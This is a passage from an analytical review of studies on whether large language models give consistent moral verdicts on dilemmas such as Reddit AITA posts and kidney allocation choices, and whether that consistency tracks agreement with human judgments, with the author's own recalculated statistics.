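| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 75% | 12.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | −0.52 | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.65 | 0.21 | 88.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 55.3% | 31.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.41 | −0.03 | 60.8% | 14.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.37 | −0.29 | 1% | 79.2% |

The paper doesn't report a correlation between consistency and agreement, so the present author calculated the correlations here from its figures. Pearson's *r* is about 0.43 for all seven models and about 0.84 without Mistral. The 95% confidence interval for all seven runs from −0.48 to 0.89, which includes both a moderate negative relation and a strong positive one. The correlation without Mistral is just statistically significant by the usual test, but only because Mistral, the outlier, is excluded. Leaving out Llama 2 instead lowers the correlation to 0.24.

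Much of the pattern comes from a gap between the four commercial models and the three small open models. The commercial models average 0.75 on consistency and 0.22 on agreement, while the open models average 0.50 and −0.28. The groups differ in size and training, and either difference could have raised the commercial models' scores on both measures.

Choosing a model for its consistency can mean choosing one that agrees less with people. Mistral repeated its verdicts more reliably than PaLM 2 but agreed least with the forum, because it had a steady habit of blaming nobody (39.4% of posts) or everybody (35.5%), which Redditors rarely do. Among the models that agreed with people to some degree, Claude Haiku was the most consistent, but GPT-4's agreement was twice as high. Mistral disproves any rule that consistent models agree with people, but one exception doesn't show that consistency and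 agreement are unrelated.

A model can also agree with people only because it favors one verdict. On the post about the sister and the emergency contraception, Llama 2 gave the forum's official verdict and Claude Haiku didn't. But Llama 2 blamed the poster in nearly four out of five posts, so it was likely to agree with the forum whenever the forum blamed the poster.

The negative alphas should be read with caution. If alpha treats the five verdicts as unordered categories, the verdict shares that the paper reports would give Mistral about −0.38 even if it never agreed with the forum, so the published −0.52 would be impossible. The published values seem to come from a version of alpha that treats verdicts as numbers on a scale. If we number the verdicts from 0 to 4 in the order the paper lists them, two unrelated sets of verdicts with the reported shares would score about −0.54 for Mistral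 and −0.28 for Llama 2, close to the published −0.52 and −0.29. If the paper did this, the two low scores mostly reflect how often each model uses each verdict, and every alpha in the table depends partly on an arbitrary numbering.

However, Mistral's agreement with the forum is poor even when measured without alpha. Given the verdict shares, Mistral could have matched the forum on at most about 20% of posts, and Llama 2 on at most about 22%. A program that always answered "not the asshole" would have matched on 76%.

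The two most consistent models, Claude Haiku and GPT-4, also disagreed with each other a good deal. Their alpha with each other was 0.27, far below the 0.85 or more that each had with itself. Consistency therefore did not lead them to a shared view that people might also hold.

All seven models are now several generations old, and newer ones vary less from run to run. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured an average normalised entropy of 0.043 for GPT-4.1 and 0.055 for Claude 3.7, compared with 0.157 for DeepSeek. When models differ so little in consistency, a correlation with agreement is harder to detect. Models differ more on other tests. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), they matched people's intuitive votes on 62% to 88% of dilemmas, and kept their verdict 73% to 97% of the time when the prompt also stated the consequences of each choice. Those consequences are new information that can justify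 a different verdict, so the second range isn't a pure measure of consistency.

### When people are split

Russo and colleagues compare models with the full spread of human opinion on 1,618 AITA dilemmas, which agreement with a single ruling doesn't capture. They use 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. Their score, Δ, is the gap between people and the model in the share of "acceptable" verdicts, so a lower Δ means closer agreement.

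A perfectly consistent model cannot match a split in people's verdicts, and a little variation hardly helps. If two runs of a model agree 95% of the time, the model must give one of the two verdicts in about 97% of runs. On a question that divides people 60–40, its distance from the human split is therefore still at least 0.37.

The table compares perfectly consistent models with a program that tosses a coin.

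| Share of people in the majority | Always sides with majority | Always sides with minority | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 65% | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Russo and colleagues' dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas at each of these five levels of consensus, so the averages in the last row roughly apply to it. The GPT models' average distance from people was about 0.25, roughly the same as for coin flips or a model that always sided with the majority. The average is therefore a poor measure of how well a model understands people, and the results by level of consensus are more informative. The models came close to people where at least 90% agreed, which coin flips would not. Where people were almost evenly split, the distance rose to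 about 0.34 for the GPT models, which often settled on one verdict.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 makes a model less consistent, and it brought all ten models closer to people. Their average distance from people fell from 0.35 to 0.29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved the most, from 0.41 to 0.29, and Qwen 1.5 the least, from 0.34 to 0.31. Russo and colleagues used temperature 1 for their main results because models did better at that setting.

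Some of that improvement is automatic. If a model always gives the majority verdict on a question that splits people 70–30, any random variation moves it towards the human split, even if the variation is unrelated to how contested the question is. The score at temperature 0 also suggests that the models sometimes gave the minority verdict, because a consistent model that never did so would score about 0.25 instead of 0.35. If these cases were spread evenly over the dilemmas, the models gave the minority verdict on about a fifth of them. The share would be higher if the cases were mostly dilemmas that split people almost evenly.

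Variation between models helped as well. Russo and colleagues formed a council that drew each answer from a randomly chosen model. Its distance was 0.22, slightly better than that of the best single model. They then gave each run a different set of moral values to weigh, drawn from the reasons people had given on similar topics, which reduced the distance to 0.08. Because this method deliberately gives the model different starting points for the same question, its answers match the spread of human judgments more closely but are less consistent when resampled.

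A single answer can describe a split in opinion without any of this variation. In another test, Russo and colleagues combined several sets of values into one reply meant to reflect a range of reasonable views. A hundred participants gave these replies scores 0.35 points higher than ordinary ones on a seven-point scale for reflecting more than one perspective. Overall, participants preferred the combined replies in only 51.6% of comparisons.

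Wording also affects how closely models agree with people. Before the main tests, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini retell every post without the forum's language. On the original posts, models matched people well when over 90% of people supported the narrator, but much less well when over 90% opposed the narrator. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, was 0.12 in the first case and above 0.35 in the second. After the retelling, it was 0.12 and 0.14. Some verdicts must have changed with the wording, and the change brought models closer to people. On posts where most people opposed the narrator, a model that supported the narrator in both versions would have been more consistent but agreed with people less.

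### The same verdict on different grounds

Where people mostly agree, leading models now closely match their judgments, but often for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people relabel each of 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 88.9% of items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3%. Four open models scored between 78.5% and 85.9%.

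The leading models agree with the majority of three annotators about as often as any two annotators agreed with each other, which was on 88.1% of items. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a majority label varies less than one person's label. With two possible labels, a pairwise agreement of 88.1% implies that all three annotators agreed on about 82% of items. On average, each annotator then matched the majority about 94% of the time, although this counts the annotator's own vote. A fourth person would probably match the majority between 88% and 94% of the time, which puts the leading models at the bottom of the human range or just below it.

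The advantage of larger models was uneven. Gemma improved from 78.5% at 12 billion parameters to 85.9% at 27 billion. The whole gain came from the utilitarian items, where the smaller model scored 50.5%, close to chance. On the other four parts, both versions averaged about 85%.

Machidon and colleagues also asked people and models to choose the reasons for their verdicts from a fixed list. In one item, someone who should pay cash at a toll booth refuses because the car is stolen. Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. Across the items about duties and excuses, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9% of the time), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The models also cited broken promises less often than people did.

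People also often gave different reasons from one another. When annotators judged an everyday act wrong, they could pick several of ten principles, such as harm or honesty. The overlap between two lists is the number of principles they share divided by the number that appear in either list. This overlap averaged 0.42 between two annotators and 0.35 between an annotator and a model, so models differed from people only a little more than people differed from each other. Overlap among the leading models was 0.69, and they gave the same verdict on 91.2% of items, agreeing more often than the annotators did. Agreement among these models is therefore poor evidence that people share their reasons.

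Different grounds could lead to different verdicts in new cases. If the car in the example were borrowed instead of stolen, a model that had objected to the theft might accept the excuse, while a person who thought the excuse irrelevant would still reject it. Machidon and colleagues suggest that models may generalise differently for this reason, but they didn't test this. They also caution that the grounds a model states may not be what produced its verdict.

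### How often people repeat their own verdicts

Sachdeva and van Nuenen could not give Reddit users a consistency score, because individuals had not judged the same post repeatedly. Other researchers have asked people the same moral questions more than once, and the inconsistency in people's answers limits how closely any model can match them.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people whether somebody should sacrifice one person to save five in six scenarios. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, then again six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. About half of the ratings (49%) changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These reversals ranged from 8% to 20%, depending on the scenario.

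Few of these changes seem to have come from reflection. After a third session, only about 17% of the earlier shifts came from participants who said they had changed their minds through thought or discussion. The changes also tended not to last, since people who had shifted once were more likely to shift again. Some of the shifts may be measurement error, such as careless answers to an online survey, and people might be more consistent in real decisions.

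If we ignore answers at the midpoint, the reversal rate gives a rough ceiling on how often a model could match people's answers, even if it knew which side each participant usually takes on each question. If everyone is equally unsteady, a 14% reversal rate means that people give their usual answer about 92% of the time, because 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 is roughly 0.14. If instead some judgments are coin tosses and the rest never change, 28% must be coin tosses, and the model would match 86% of answers. The ceiling is therefore somewhere between 86% and 92%.

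Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated the correlation between the two sessions across people, separately for each scenario, and found that it was 0.66. By Spearman's formula, a prediction of which participants would approve more of a given act could correlate with one session's ratings at no more than about 0.81. This limit doesn't apply to a model that rates many different acts, because it concerns differences between people rating the same act.

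Disagreement between people usually limits how closely a model can agree with them more than each person's own inconsistency does. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of two studies, 52 people saw the same six pairs of patients up to 20 times over two weeks, mixed in with other pairs.

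| Pair of patients | Choices for the more popular patient | How often participants made their own usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

A model that gives everyone the same answer can match at most the share of choices in the middle column, which is barely half for the second controversial pair. A model given each participant's usual choice could reach the share in the last column. Both limits are high for the uncontroversial pairs. This is why scores near 100% are possible on a benchmark like ETHICS, which discards disputed items, but not on a benchmark of contested dilemmas.

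The controversial pairs were chosen to divide people, so they exaggerate the difference between the two ceilings. Boerstler and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model on each participant's choices in each session and compared the predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Part of the disagreement came from the method, because models of a perfectly consistent rule agreed only 88.6% of the time.

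Scoring a model against the majority choice removes much of this noise, but helps least when opinion is nearly even. For the second controversial pair, 52.9% of choices favoured one patient, and people departed from their own usual choice 13.6% of the time, so another round of answers could produce a different majority. A perfectly consistent model that matched the first majority would then be marked wrong for giving the same verdict.

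Recent models may already be more consistent than the people they are compared with. A person who makes their usual choice 87% of the time would give the same answer three times in a row about 66% of the time, whereas GPT-4.1 did so on 96.1% of AITA posts. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but making such a model more consistent would do little to raise its agreement with people.

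Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested whether people who change their answers are harder for models to predict. They asked 404 people kidney allocation questions over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. A neural network trained to predict one person's choices at a time had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. For a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Inconsistency may not explain the whole difference, because the least stable participants also weighed more factors, which could make them harder to predict even if they never changed their minds.

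## Whether a model's steadier verdicts are the ones people share

The correlation of about 0.43 across seven models doesn't show whether the verdicts a model repeats are also the ones people share. Testing this requires comparing questions within a single model.

### Repeated votes and Redditors' votes

Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared each model's verdicts over repeated runs with the verdicts in 476,183 comments, about 44 per AITA post. For each post, they calculated the share of comments giving a particular verdict, such as "not the asshole". They then averaged that share separately over posts where the model chose that verdict in none, some or all of its runs.

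The more votes GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Haiku or PaLM 2 gave a verdict, the larger the share of Redditors who gave the same verdict tended to be, for both "not the asshole" and "you're the asshole". That share also rose with the number of models that chose the verdict, most steeply between three and five of the seven.

For Llama 2 and Gemma, consistency had no clear relation to agreement with Redditors. Llama 2 answered "you're the asshole" so often that getting that verdict three times revealed little about the post. Gemma's verdicts had almost no relation to Redditors', even when it repeated them.

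Even for the four commercial models, the trend doesn't quite show that people tend to share a model's steadier verdicts. A model that never answers "not the asshole" to a post may be giving some other verdict every time. In a made-up example, 85% of commenters say "not the asshole" on posts where the model says so three times, and 60% say it on posts where the model never does. The percentage rises with the number of times the model gives that answer, but on the second group of posts the model may be steadily giving a verdict that at most 40% of commenters share.

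A better test compares posts where the model gave the same verdict in two of three runs with posts where it did so in all three. If more Redditors agree with the verdict in the second group, unanimity across runs adds information beyond the verdict itself. The upward trend suggests this is so, but an average share doesn't show how often most Redditors agreed with a steady verdict.

### Questions with an answer key

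On questions with known answers, how consistently a model answers a question can be only weakly related to whether it is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, which participants in a graduate computer science course had collected by putting each question to a model 50 times. Across twelve comparisons, the rank correlation between a model's consistency on a question and its accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

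The link between consistency and accuracy was weakest for GPT-4.1, the most consistent model on the science questions. It gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs on 77% of those questions. Keeping only these questions would have raised the accuracy of its most common answer from 48% to 52%. The same filter helped the smaller GPT-4.1 mini more, raising its accuracy from 58% to 72% when it reasoned step by step.

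*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) measured how many errors someone would miss by double-checking only the inconsistent answers. On four sets of financial questions, 60% of wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.8, and for most of these the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

The relation could be stronger on moral questions, because the reference verdicts come from people and models learn from text people wrote, so a verdict a model repeats may well be a common one. It could also be weaker, because developers train models to respond to moral questions in ways that many people don't.

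### How easily verdicts flip

Rewording provides another way to find unreliable verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 AITA posts from January to March 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eleven altered versions of each:

- **Surface edits (three versions):** These remove a sentence, change a trivial detail or add an irrelevant one, such as the weather.
- **Point-of-view changes (two versions):** These retell the post in the first or third person without the forum's language.
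- **Persuasion cues (six versions):** These add a remark that favours or harms the narrator, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

Four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered versions. A verdict counts as a flip if it differs from the one the model gave most often in three runs on the original post. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on 100 unaltered posts, in which the models had no list of verdicts to choose from.

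| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Three original runs not identical | No verdict labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 69% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 55% |

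Changing the point of view affected verdicts far more than surface edits did. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. A persuasion cue can add relevant information, so flipping in response to one may be reasonable.

Some irrelevant details probably do change models' verdicts, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the effect of surface edits as mostly noise because models also disagree with themselves on the original posts. GPT-4.1's verdicts flipped after surface edits almost twice as often as its three runs on the original posts disagreed. Even this comparison overstates the noise, because it counts any disagreement among the three runs, while a flip is a difference between one new verdict and the most common of the three. If a model's verdicts on a post vary between two options, one more run on the original post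 would differ from the most common verdict only one-third to two-thirds as often as the three runs disagree.

The 55% flip rate without verdict labels is harder to interpret. The models received only the post and replied freely, and GPT-4.1-mini sorted each reply into one of five categories. In a check on 59 replies, two people agreed 67.8% of the time, but GPT-4.1-mini matched one of them only 47.5% of the time and the other 55.9%. Many flips could therefore be sorting errors. GPT-4.1-mini also sorted 21% of the replies as giving no verdict. The 100 posts had equal numbers of four verdicts, which gave extra weight to the rarer and less stable ones. The 55% therefore isn't directly comparable with the 24.3% for point of view.

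Sorting errors don't fully explain the changed verdicts, though. GPT-4.1-mini agreed well with people on the simpler question of whether a reply faulted the narrator. In the full sample of 1,200 original and altered posts, removing the labels changed the answer to that question in 875 cases, and in 775 of them the verdict went from faulting the narrator to not faulting them. A model that blames someone when asked for a verdict may offer only sympathy and practical advice when it isn't asked for one.

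### Predicting flips from repeated runs

If repeated runs could identify the fragile verdicts, a user could find them without rewording anything. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on 200 dilemmas, running each model 15 times per dilemma at a temperature of 0.4. They measured the scatter of the verdicts with normalised entropy:

NE = −(1/log *K*) × Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*.

Here *K* is the number of possible verdicts (five) and *pₖ* is the share of runs that gave verdict *k*. A 10–5 split has an entropy of 0.40. A 14–1 split, the smallest possible variation, has an entropy of 0.15, so GPT-4.1's average of 0.043 means that its verdicts varied on at most about 28% of the dilemmas.

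Van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1. Using run 1 for both would have biased the test. Suppose a model gives an unusual verdict in its first run and its normal verdict in the other fourteen. Including the unusual verdict would raise the entropy, and using it as the baseline would make the altered versions look like flips, since the model mostly returns to its normal verdict.

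Verdicts did flip more often on dilemmas with higher entropy. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, so entropy accounted for between 5% and 24% of the variation in flip rates. The paper's abstract gives higher correlations, from 0.37 to 0.71, without explaining the difference. They may come from a calculation that included the first run. The lower figures are safer to use because the paper ties them to the split-sample method.

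Splitting the sample doesn't remove all the overlap between the two measures. On a dilemma where a model's verdicts split 10–5, two runs on the same text give different verdicts about 44% of the time. The paper's fitted curves predict flips in 35% to 55% of cases at that level of entropy. Ordinary variation between runs could therefore account for most of the flips on these dilemmas.

At an entropy of 0.05, two runs would differ only about 3% of the time, but the curves still predict flips in 15% to 25% of cases, so the edits must be causing most of those flips. High entropy is a good reason to expect a different verdict next time, but low entropy is only limited evidence that a verdict will stay the same after rewording.

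Entropy and the flip rate both compare a model's verdicts with one another, not with people's, so their correlation shows only that one kind of instability predicts another. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not compare the models' verdicts with the forum's.

The researchers compared the models with one another. Before any edits, two models gave the same verdict on 70.8% of dilemmas on average. On dilemmas where an edit flipped at least one model's verdict, agreement between models rose by 1.8 percentage points after the edit. The researchers infer that many flips bring an outlying model into line with the others. If people also reject the outlying verdicts, they would share fewer of the models' fragile verdicts than of their stable ones. But the increase is small, and several models can agree on a verdict that most people would reject.

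### Hard questions and model errors

A verdict may be fragile because the dilemma is a close call or because the model judges it badly. "No one at fault" was the most fragile verdict in the study, which makes it a useful test case.

The paper gives two flip rates for this verdict, 30.2% and 54.0%, and the lower one is more plausible. The 54.0% appears alongside rates of 50.6% for "all at fault", 29.8% for blaming the narrator and 8.9% for blaming the other party. Those four rates don't fit the overall flip rate of 12.4%. The models blamed the other party in 55.6% of original posts. If those verdicts flipped 8.9% of the time and nearly all the others flipped at least 29.8% of the time, the overall rate would be about 18% or more.

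In one of these dilemmas, a man's girlfriend, who gets severe anxiety from caffeine, asks him to make her a cup of Earl Grey. He tries to nudge her towards something else, and she feels judged. Three of the four models blamed nobody, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. An edited version kept his actions the same but replaced his closing question, which asked whether he was at fault, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models then blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic" in its explanation.

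The dilemma is a close call, and a reasonable person could excuse him or fault him for interfering. That explains why a small edit can change the model's verdict, but it doesn't justify the change. His confidence may reveal a little about his attitude, but it has little bearing on whether the nudge was wrong.

Giving both versions to a group of people would help separate the two explanations. If people split about evenly on both, the dilemma is hard and has no shared verdict. If they largely agree on one verdict for both versions, a model that changes its verdict is making an error by their standards. If they too turn against the man after the edit, the model is responding to the wording as people do.

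Without such data, disagreement between models is a rough indication of how difficult a dilemma is. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined the written reasoning of three models for signs that they had rechecked a conclusion, for example by making the strongest case for the other side. The models agreed with one another on 24.6% of the dilemmas where they rechecked most and 81.7% of those where they rechecked least, which suggests that some dilemmas are difficult for models in general. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that when one model rechecked its conclusion on a dilemma, the others did so 85.2% of the time, which they take as a sign that the dilemma prompts the rechecking. This is less convincing, because the overall rate of rechecking is 85.6% according to an appendix. If that figure is right, the models don't recheck the same dilemmas any more often than chance would predict.

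Some flips also matter less than others. A change from "no one at fault" to "other party at fault", for example, leaves the narrator cleared. Across all the edited posts, 58% of flips moved the narrator from cleared to blamed or the reverse. The share was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen. A consistency score based on all five verdicts therefore understates GPT-4.1's reliability for someone who only wants to know whether they did wrong.

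### Steady verdicts where people disagree

Models' verdicts often don't vary most where people disagree, which suggests that models don't vary mainly on hard questions. When models settled on one verdict for the evenly split dilemmas that Russo and colleagues used, it was usually "acceptable". A user who saw ten identical answers to such a dilemma could easily conclude, wrongly, that most people would agree. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) similarly found that when the considerations were closely balanced, people often declined to choose which patient should receive a kidney, while models rarely did.

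Studies of other subjective tasks have tested whether models are less certain about the items on which people disagree. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) used judgements of whether a statement follows from a text or an image. The median rank correlation between the models' entropy and people's was 0.235 for texts and 0.147 for images. For labelling the emotions in short texts, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) measured correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 for four general-purpose models. A smaller model trained on human emotion labels reached 0.47, so such training may help. None of the items in these studies was a moral dilemma, but the results suggest that the spread of a model's answers is at best a weak guide to whether people disagree.

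Models can also differ from people where people agree most. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) studied Reddit posts about relationships and compared how often models and top-rated comments advised leaving. The gap was 0.17 on posts where at least half of the comments leaned towards leaving, and 0.34 where at least 80% did. Part of this increase is automatic, because a stricter threshold selects posts where people are more likely to advise leaving. A model that gave everyone the same cautious advice would be very consistent, but it would differ most from people in the clearest cases, including those involving abuse.

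### Asking a model how sure it is

Instead of measuring variation across runs, a user can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This stated confidence does not measure consistency, because a model can report the highest possible confidence and still give a different verdict in the next run.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts*, tested whether such reports are informative. They had 727 people, representative of the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, rate the morality of short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Three GPT models rated the same 144 scenarios. Each model also estimated how much people's ratings would vary and stated its confidence in its own rating, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

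The table gives correlations across the scenarios. Human disagreement is the standard deviation of people's ratings, and a model's error is the distance between its rating and the human average.

| Model | Predicted and actual human disagreement | Confidence and human disagreement | Confidence and the model's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.44 | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.41 | −0.32 | +0.20 |
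| GPT-5 | 0.49 | −0.44 | −0.02 |

The models predicted human disagreement fairly well. Their direct estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the actual figure at 0.32 to 0.53. They also reported less confidence on scenarios that divided people.

The models' confidence scores did not reliably predict their errors. Useful scores would be clearly lower when errors were larger, but GPT-5's had almost no correlation with error, and GPT-4o mini made larger errors when it reported more confidence. The models' ratings of the scenarios still correlated strongly with the human averages (0.93 to 0.97), so poor ratings do not explain this result, and the remaining errors were mostly differences of degree.

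GPT-5's confidence fell where people disagreed but didn't track its errors, even though models generally made larger errors on scenarios that divided people. These findings are compatible because two moderate correlations can combine into a weak one. Human disagreement and the identity of the model together explained 20.6% of the variation in error, so disagreement alone had a correlation with error of roughly 0.45 at most. If confidence were related to error only through human disagreement, the correlation between GPT-5's confidence and its error would be no stronger than about −0.44 × 0.45, or −0.20. Disagreement is also linked to error partly because the average human rating is less precise when ratings vary more.

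GPT-5's confidence was more useful when the model estimated what share of people would choose each rating. Its estimates were closer to the real distribution on scenarios where it had reported more confidence, with correlations between confidence and error of −0.33 to −0.40. GPT-3.5's estimates were further from the real distribution where it had reported more confidence.

Dillion and colleagues also used survey questions about family values from 32 countries, and again the relationship between confidence and error depended on the model. Across 36 questions, with the countries combined, higher confidence went with larger errors for GPT-4.1 (a correlation of 0.35) and smaller errors for Llama 3.3 (−0.39). A user would need human data to find out which pattern their model follows.

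Dillion and colleagues found that asking a model to predict the spread of human ratings, or the share of people choosing each rating, was usually more accurate than measuring how much the model's own ratings varied across runs. To measure that variation, they ran each scenario 500 times per model and treated the ratings as if they came from 500 people. This was consistently among the least accurate methods. Measured consistency could still help to rank questions by how much people disagree, because a model's ratings might vary too little on every scenario and yet vary more on the contested ones.

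## What consistency shows when leading models nearly all pass

Consistency scores can rank models only if they differ, and on simple rewording tests the leading models of 2026 hardly differ at all. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Sai Sourabh Madur gave 100 moral scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model judged every scenario three times with its reasoning mode off and three times with it on. (Gemini always reasons a little, so "off" was its lowest setting.)

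With or without reasoning, each model's three yes-or-no verdicts on a scenario differed for at most seven scenarios. Twenty of the scenarios were ten questions, each worded two ways. In each mode, every model gave matching verdicts on both wordings of nine or ten questions, and only Qwen matched on all ten in both modes. Madur had expected rewording to change more verdicts.

Ten pairs are too few to show that the models are nearly perfect. A model that gives matching verdicts on 85% of all such pairs would still have a 54% chance of scoring nine or ten out of ten.

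### Why scores near the maximum cannot rank models

With reasoning off, three models scored ten and two scored nine. If all five had the same true rate of 96%, chance alone would typically produce a wider spread of scores (a standard deviation of 0.62, compared with the actual 0.55). The test therefore gives no reason to think that Qwen is more consistent than GPT-5.5.

A small test can also miss real differences between models. Suppose one model gives matching verdicts on 98% of pairs and another on 90%, so the second contradicts itself five times as often. On a ten-pair test, the more consistent model would score higher 58% of the time, tie 35% and score lower 7%.

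This noise weakens any measured correlation between consistency and accuracy. Suppose the true consistency of a group of models averages 94%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If each pair is an independent trial, a ten-pair test adds random error with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, and true differences account for only about 14% of the variance in scores. Under Spearman's attenuation formula, a perfect correlation with accuracy would then be measured as about 0.37, compared with 0.97 if the test had 1,000 pairs.

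More pairs don't solve a second problem. Models near the maximum vary little in consistency, while everything else that affects their accuracy may vary as much as before. If the relation is linear with a correlation of *r* in a varied group, and the spread in consistency shrinks to a fraction *k* of its former size, the correlation becomes

*r*′ = *rk* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²).

A correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.18 when the spread of scores shrinks to a quarter of its original size. A weak correlation among leading models would therefore be poor evidence that consistency and accuracy are unrelated in general.

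### Steady models that disagree

With reasoning off, Madur's five models all gave the same majority verdict on 79 scenarios and split on the other 21. In one of the 21, the question is whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five workers. Gemini judged this permissible with a confidence of 5 out of 5, and the other four judged it impermissible, each with a confidence of 4. No model varied its verdict on more than seven scenarios, so each gave the same verdict every time on at least 14 of the 21.

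Krippendorff's alpha among the five models was 0.78 on all 100 scenarios but only 0.08, near chance level, on the 21 disputed ones. As the paper acknowledges, much of that drop comes from how Madur selected the 21, because leaving out every unanimous scenario removes most of the agreement. Even if four of the five models had agreed on each of the 21, alpha would have reached only about 0.2. The models still agreed more than they would have by answering at random. On average, 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed on a disputed scenario, compared with 4.7 matching pairs for five coin tosses that don't all land the same way.

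If every scenario has one right answer, the splits show how many verdicts must be wrong. A four-to-one split contains six agreeing pairs of models, and a three-to-two split contains four. The reported average of 5.4 fits only 15 splits of the first kind and six of the second:

(15 × 6 + 6 × 4) ÷ 21 ≈ 5.4.

Each four-to-one split contains at least one wrong verdict and each three-to-two split contains at least two, so at least 15 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 27 of the 500 verdicts are wrong, or 5.4%. The general bound for pairs of disagreeing models gives a slightly weaker minimum of 4.8%. On the 21 disputed scenarios alone, at least 26% of the verdicts are wrong.

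These are minimums because they are calculated as if the majority were always right and the 79 unanimous verdicts contained no shared mistakes. Many of the scenarios are textbook cases that the models have probably seen in training, so their unanimity may be partly due to memorization.

Turning on reasoning barely changes the result. It raised the average number of agreeing pairs on the 21 scenarios from 5.4 to 6.7, but produced one dissenting verdict on each of four scenarios that had been unanimous. Based on the reported changes, the minimum number of wrong verdicts with reasoning on is 24 or 25.

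A pluralist would reply that some moral questions have no single right answer. Madur notes that philosophers also disagree about most of the disputed cases, which include animal research, consensual cannibalism and trade in body parts. If none of the 21 cases has a single right answer, the minimum number of errors is zero. Madur collected no human verdicts, so the study can't show whether people split on the same cases.

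That reply works less well for two of the 21, both from the paraphrase pairs. In each pair, the models all agreed on one wording and split on the other. With reasoning off, there were only two flips, one by GPT-5.5 and one by Gemini, so each must account for one of the splits. A pluralist can accept either verdict on a question, but it is harder to defend a model that gives both verdicts when the same question is reworded.

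On the other eight pairs, all five models agreed with one another on both wordings. The paraphrase test therefore consisted mostly of questions that were easy for the models, so its high scores are little evidence of how they would answer reworded versions of the 19 other disputed scenarios.

### Answering no to opposite questions

A model that passes one rewording test can fail another, even on logic problems with definite answers. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 groups of such problems. GPT-5.4-mini got both versions right every time when "not both A and B" was reworded as "not A or not B", but only 72.4% of the time when "if A then B" was reworded as "if not B then not A". Its overall score was 60.3%.

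The same happens with moral questions. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave matching answers on all ten of Madur's pairs. But in the agent scenarios by Libert and colleagues, rewording alone changed how often it acted by up to 99 percentage points.

An ordinary paraphrase also keeps the direction of the question, so it can't reveal a model's tendency to answer "no" regardless of the question. For example, someone might be on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A model that answers "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call instead of helping?" gives contradictory answers, but it could still answer every paraphrase of either question consistently.

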